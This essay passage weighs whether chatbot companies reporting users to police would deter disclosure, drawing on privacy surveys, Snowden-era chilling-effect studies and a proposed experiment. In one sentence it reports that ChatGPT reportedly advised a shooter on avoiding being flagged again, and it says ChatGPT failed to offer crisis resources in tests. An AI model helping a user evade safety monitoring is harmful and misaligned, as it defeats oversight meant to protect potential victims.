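In DuckDuckGo's June 2026 *Survey* of 1,944 US adults, only 25% knew that courts or law enforcement can subpoena AI chats. The company asked about six facts in all, including that employees may read conversations, and 43% knew none of them. Among people who use AI, 32% had told a chatbot something they kept from a friend, relative, colleague, doctor or therapist. The figure was 43% for parents living with children and 25% for users without children at home.

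DuckDuckGo markets itself as a privacy company and uses the survey to promote its own chatbot, Duck.ai, so it benefits if readers distrust other chatbots. It set quotas for age, gender and region but didn't weight the results. None of the six facts in the survey concerned a company reporting a user on its own initiative. Awareness of referrals could be higher than 25%, because arrests make the news, but most users probably don't know the rules.

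Users who don't know about a referral policy can't be deterred by it, which limits any chilling effect. Their current openness with chatbots therefore doesn't show that they accept being monitored.

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested more directly what users accept. They showed each of 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios in which someone received the user's chats. The scenarios varied randomly in seven features, such as the recipient, the purpose and whether anyone had asked the user for consent. Participants rated each scenario from 0 to 100 for how appropriate it was and how much it would concern them.

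The average appropriateness rating was 37.6, below the neutral point of 50. The researchers' model predicts a rating of only about 41 even for sharing anonymized chats with a hospital after asking for consent. Failing to inform users lowered the rating by about four points, and leaving in personal details lowered it by about two. Ratings were about the same whether users were told about the collection or asked for their consent. They did not differ detectably when the recipient was a government agency or when the purpose was "fighting terrorism".

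The results don't show that users are indifferent to their chats going to the police, because none of the scenarios involved the police or a person in immediate danger. The researchers also estimated the effect of each recipient and each purpose separately, so they could have missed a combination that users find acceptable. With seven recipients and eight purposes, only about 160 of the 9,000 scenarios would have paired a government agency with fighting terrorism.

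The result about informing users is more useful here. Officers need to find the person, so a company can't make a referral anonymous, but it can explain its rule beforehand. Tran and colleagues' results suggest that this would make disclosure slightly more acceptable, by four points out of 100.

People's stated views on privacy are a poor guide to what they tell chatbots. In the same survey, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive and most doubted that theirs would stay private, yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT and about a quarter had used it for mental-health support. Participants in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) likewise shared sensitive details about their sexual and reproductive health, often because they wanted a personalized answer. Only two participants, both with technical backgrounds, worried about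 sharing sensitive details regardless of the subject.

### What happened after the Snowden revelations

The strongest evidence that surveillance changes what people do online comes from studies comparing behavior before and after June 2013, when newspapers published Snowden's documents about the US National Security Agency (NSA).

Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) used monthly view counts from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 English Wikipedia articles. Penney chose articles that matched terrorism-related keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He fitted separate trends to the months before and after the revelations and estimated the sudden change between them.

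Views fell immediately by more than 30%. Wars in Gaza had caused spikes in traffic to the article on Hamas, so Penney repeated the analysis without that article and found a drop of just under 25%. The trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

Wikipedia traffic in general also fell that June. The table compares the immediate changes Penney estimated for different groups of articles.

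| Articles | Change in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, without Hamas | Just under −25% | Yes |
| The 30 terrorism articles rated most privacy-sensitive | −26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies and related topics | −19%, or −7% after a statistical correction | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and power grids | −2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Yes |

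If the general decline explains 15 points of the fall in views of terrorism articles, about 10 points remain, which is a substantial effect but less certain than the headline figure of 25–30%. The estimate for the security articles is 19% or 7% depending on the statistical method, which shows how noisy these monthly figures are. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the revelations, in which case a return to normal could be mistaken for an effect of fear of the NSA.

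Penney acknowledges other limits. He had no true control group because the surveillance could affect everyone. The data didn't show which country readers were in, and because he counted page views, he couldn't tell whether people had given up on a topic or read about it somewhere else.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) examined Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries. They had independent raters judge how sensitive each term was, to compare searches that might attract the government's attention with more ordinary ones. Penney gives their main result as a 5% fall in searches for privacy-sensitive terms. One version of their paper reports a fall of roughly 10% for terms that raters thought could get a searcher into trouble with the government.

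Some news reports greatly exaggerated this finding. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) disputed the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, describing the change as small but definite and visible only in the United States. Researchers also disagree about how long such effects last. According to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, searches returned to normal after a few months, but views of the terrorism articles Penney studied were still declining a year later.

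In 2017 Penney published a survey that asked American internet users how they would react to several hypothetical situations, including surveillance by the government and by companies. Respondents said government surveillance and personally addressed legal threats would deter them most. The survey covered speaking and sharing as well as reading, but people don't always do what they predict. Respondents were also reacting to a threat the researcher had just described, while most chatbot users aren't thinking about the police when they type.

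### How chatbot referral differs

These studies make it plausible that a referral policy deters some people, but their percentages don't carry over to chatbots.

| | NSA revelations | Chatbot referral | Likely effect on the chill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is watching | A government | A company that tells the police in rare cases | Smaller |
| Publicity | Major news worldwide | A paragraph in a blog post, then occasional news stories | Smaller |
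| What the watcher sees | A search or a page view | The user's own account of their thoughts and plans | Larger |
| Known consequences | Little evidence of anyone prosecuted for reading Wikipedia | Arrests of people over their chats | Larger |

A person can explain away reading about dirty bombs much more easily than telling a chatbot that he wants to kill his boss. He may also need the conversation more than a reader needs an encyclopedia article, and a strong need can outweigh fear. During the Gaza war in July 2014, readers opened Wikipedia's Hamas article more than 1.2 million times, although it was on the list of suspicious topics that Penney used.

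Chatbot use has grown despite the backlash. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although the question's wording changed slightly. The disclosure clearly didn't drive people away in large numbers. But growth in total use doesn't rule out a chilling effect, because someone can stop telling ChatGPT about violent thoughts and still ask it for recipes.

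No published experiment appears to have measured what people tell a chatbot after learning that it may report them to the police. Among recent papers that come close, *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) concerns how people feel about confiding in a chatbot they see as temporary, and *Disclose with Care* (2026) concerns privacy controls in chatbots that conduct interviews. Worry about being remembered by a chatbot is very different from worry about a police visit.

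### Does silence cost lives?

Diab argues that people increasingly use chatbots to work through difficult emotions in private. He expects these conversations to change or stop if people come to believe anything they write could lead to a police report. A chatbot can't calm someone who has stopped talking to it or point them to a hotline, and the company loses the chance to notice a real threat.

The strongest reply is that a narrow rule gives most people nothing to fear. Under the kind of rule that Cheon and colleagues propose, a user could still tell a chatbot that he is furious with his brother, as long as he has no plan to hurt him. People preparing an attack would have the most reason to keep quiet, and some may write to a chatbot anyway, as Darren Zhou did for two months.

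This reply depends on users knowing the rule and believing it, but most people will learn about referrals from headlines. A story about a woman arrested over what she called her diary may influence them more than a careful safety notice. Clearer rules could also alarm users who had assumed that nobody was reading, even as they reassure those who thought the company reported every dark remark.

The argument about silence also assumes that talking to a chatbot helps. It sometimes does, but ChatGPT has failed to offer crisis resources in many test conversations, and it reportedly advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter on how to avoid being flagged again. A dangerous person who stops having conversations like that may not become more dangerous.

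Some invented numbers show which facts matter most. Suppose that 10 million people a year tell a chatbot about violent anger, that 1,000 of them would otherwise attack someone, and that the conversation dissuades 5% of those 1,000, preventing 50 attacks. If fear of the police silences 2% of users, and dangerous users are silenced at the same rate as the rest, the chatbot prevents one fewer attack a year. Suppose also that OpenAI makes 800 referrals a year and one in 20 prevents an attack. Referrals then prevent 40 attacks a year, far more than the one that is no longer prevented because users stay silent.

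The result changes if fear mainly silences the dangerous users, because the effect on violence depends more on which users go quiet than on what share of all users do. If 80% of the 1,000 stopped talking to the chatbot, it would prevent 40 fewer attacks. That would cancel the whole benefit of the referrals even if the number of referrals didn't fall, and it probably would, because the company can't refer a conversation that never takes place.

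Suicidal users may be the larger concern. Roughly 1.5 million people a week may show signs of suicidal intent. If 2% of them kept quiet because they had heard that ChatGPT calls the police, that would be 30,000 people in one week. A company that doesn't report suicidal thoughts could reduce this misunderstanding by prominently telling users about its policy.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

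Researchers could test this effect directly by randomly assigning adult volunteers to see different notices before talking to the same chatbot. The notices would have to be true, because it would be unethical to tell people falsely that the police might read their words. OpenAI's documents contain both narrow and broad wording, so researchers could vary which true statement each volunteer sees.

| Notice shown before the chat | What the comparison would reveal |
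|---|---|
| The chatbot can make mistakes | How much people disclose with no reminder of monitoring |
| Trained staff may read flagged chats | The effect of a human reader |
| Staff may read flagged chats, and the company tells the police about imminent danger to others | The added effect of a narrow referral rule |
| Staff may read flagged chats, and the company may share data with the authorities at its discretion | The effect of vague wording compared with a narrow rule |

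The chatbot would ask everyone about a time in the past year when they were furious with someone, and later about a time when they felt hopeless. Raters who didn't know which notice a person had seen would record whether the person mentioned thoughts of violence or suicide, how much detail they gave, and whether they quit early. The chatbot would also offer a helpline or another source of support, and researchers would record who accepted.

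Because the notices are assigned at random, each group should contain about the same share of people who have had violent thoughts. If 10% mention them after the neutral notice and 8% after the narrow referral notice, a fifth of those who would have spoken probably kept quiet. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 3,200 people per group, or nearly 13,000 in total. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9% would take about 13,500 per group.

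A clinician would need to be available throughout, and the consent form would have to explain what happens if someone reveals an immediate danger. That warning might make people in every group more guarded and hide part of the effect. Volunteers also know that researchers will read their answers, so people who most value their privacy may not sign up.

A chatbot company could avoid some of these problems by showing the notices to randomly chosen users of its ordinary service. Independent researchers could use anonymous totals to compare how often each group raised violence, suicide and harmless subjects such as cooking over the next three months. If the narrow notice reduced conversations about suicide, even though it mentioned only danger to others, the company would know that users had misunderstood the rule. Neither version could show whether future attackers had begun telling the chatbot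 less, because even a million users would probably include only a few such people.

OpenAI may also be able to compare chats from before and after the August 2025 disclosure, using the measure behind its October 2025 estimate of suicidal users, if it still has the earlier chats. That comparison would be much less reliable than an experiment, because either the release of GPT-5 that August or the start of the school year could also have changed what people talked about.
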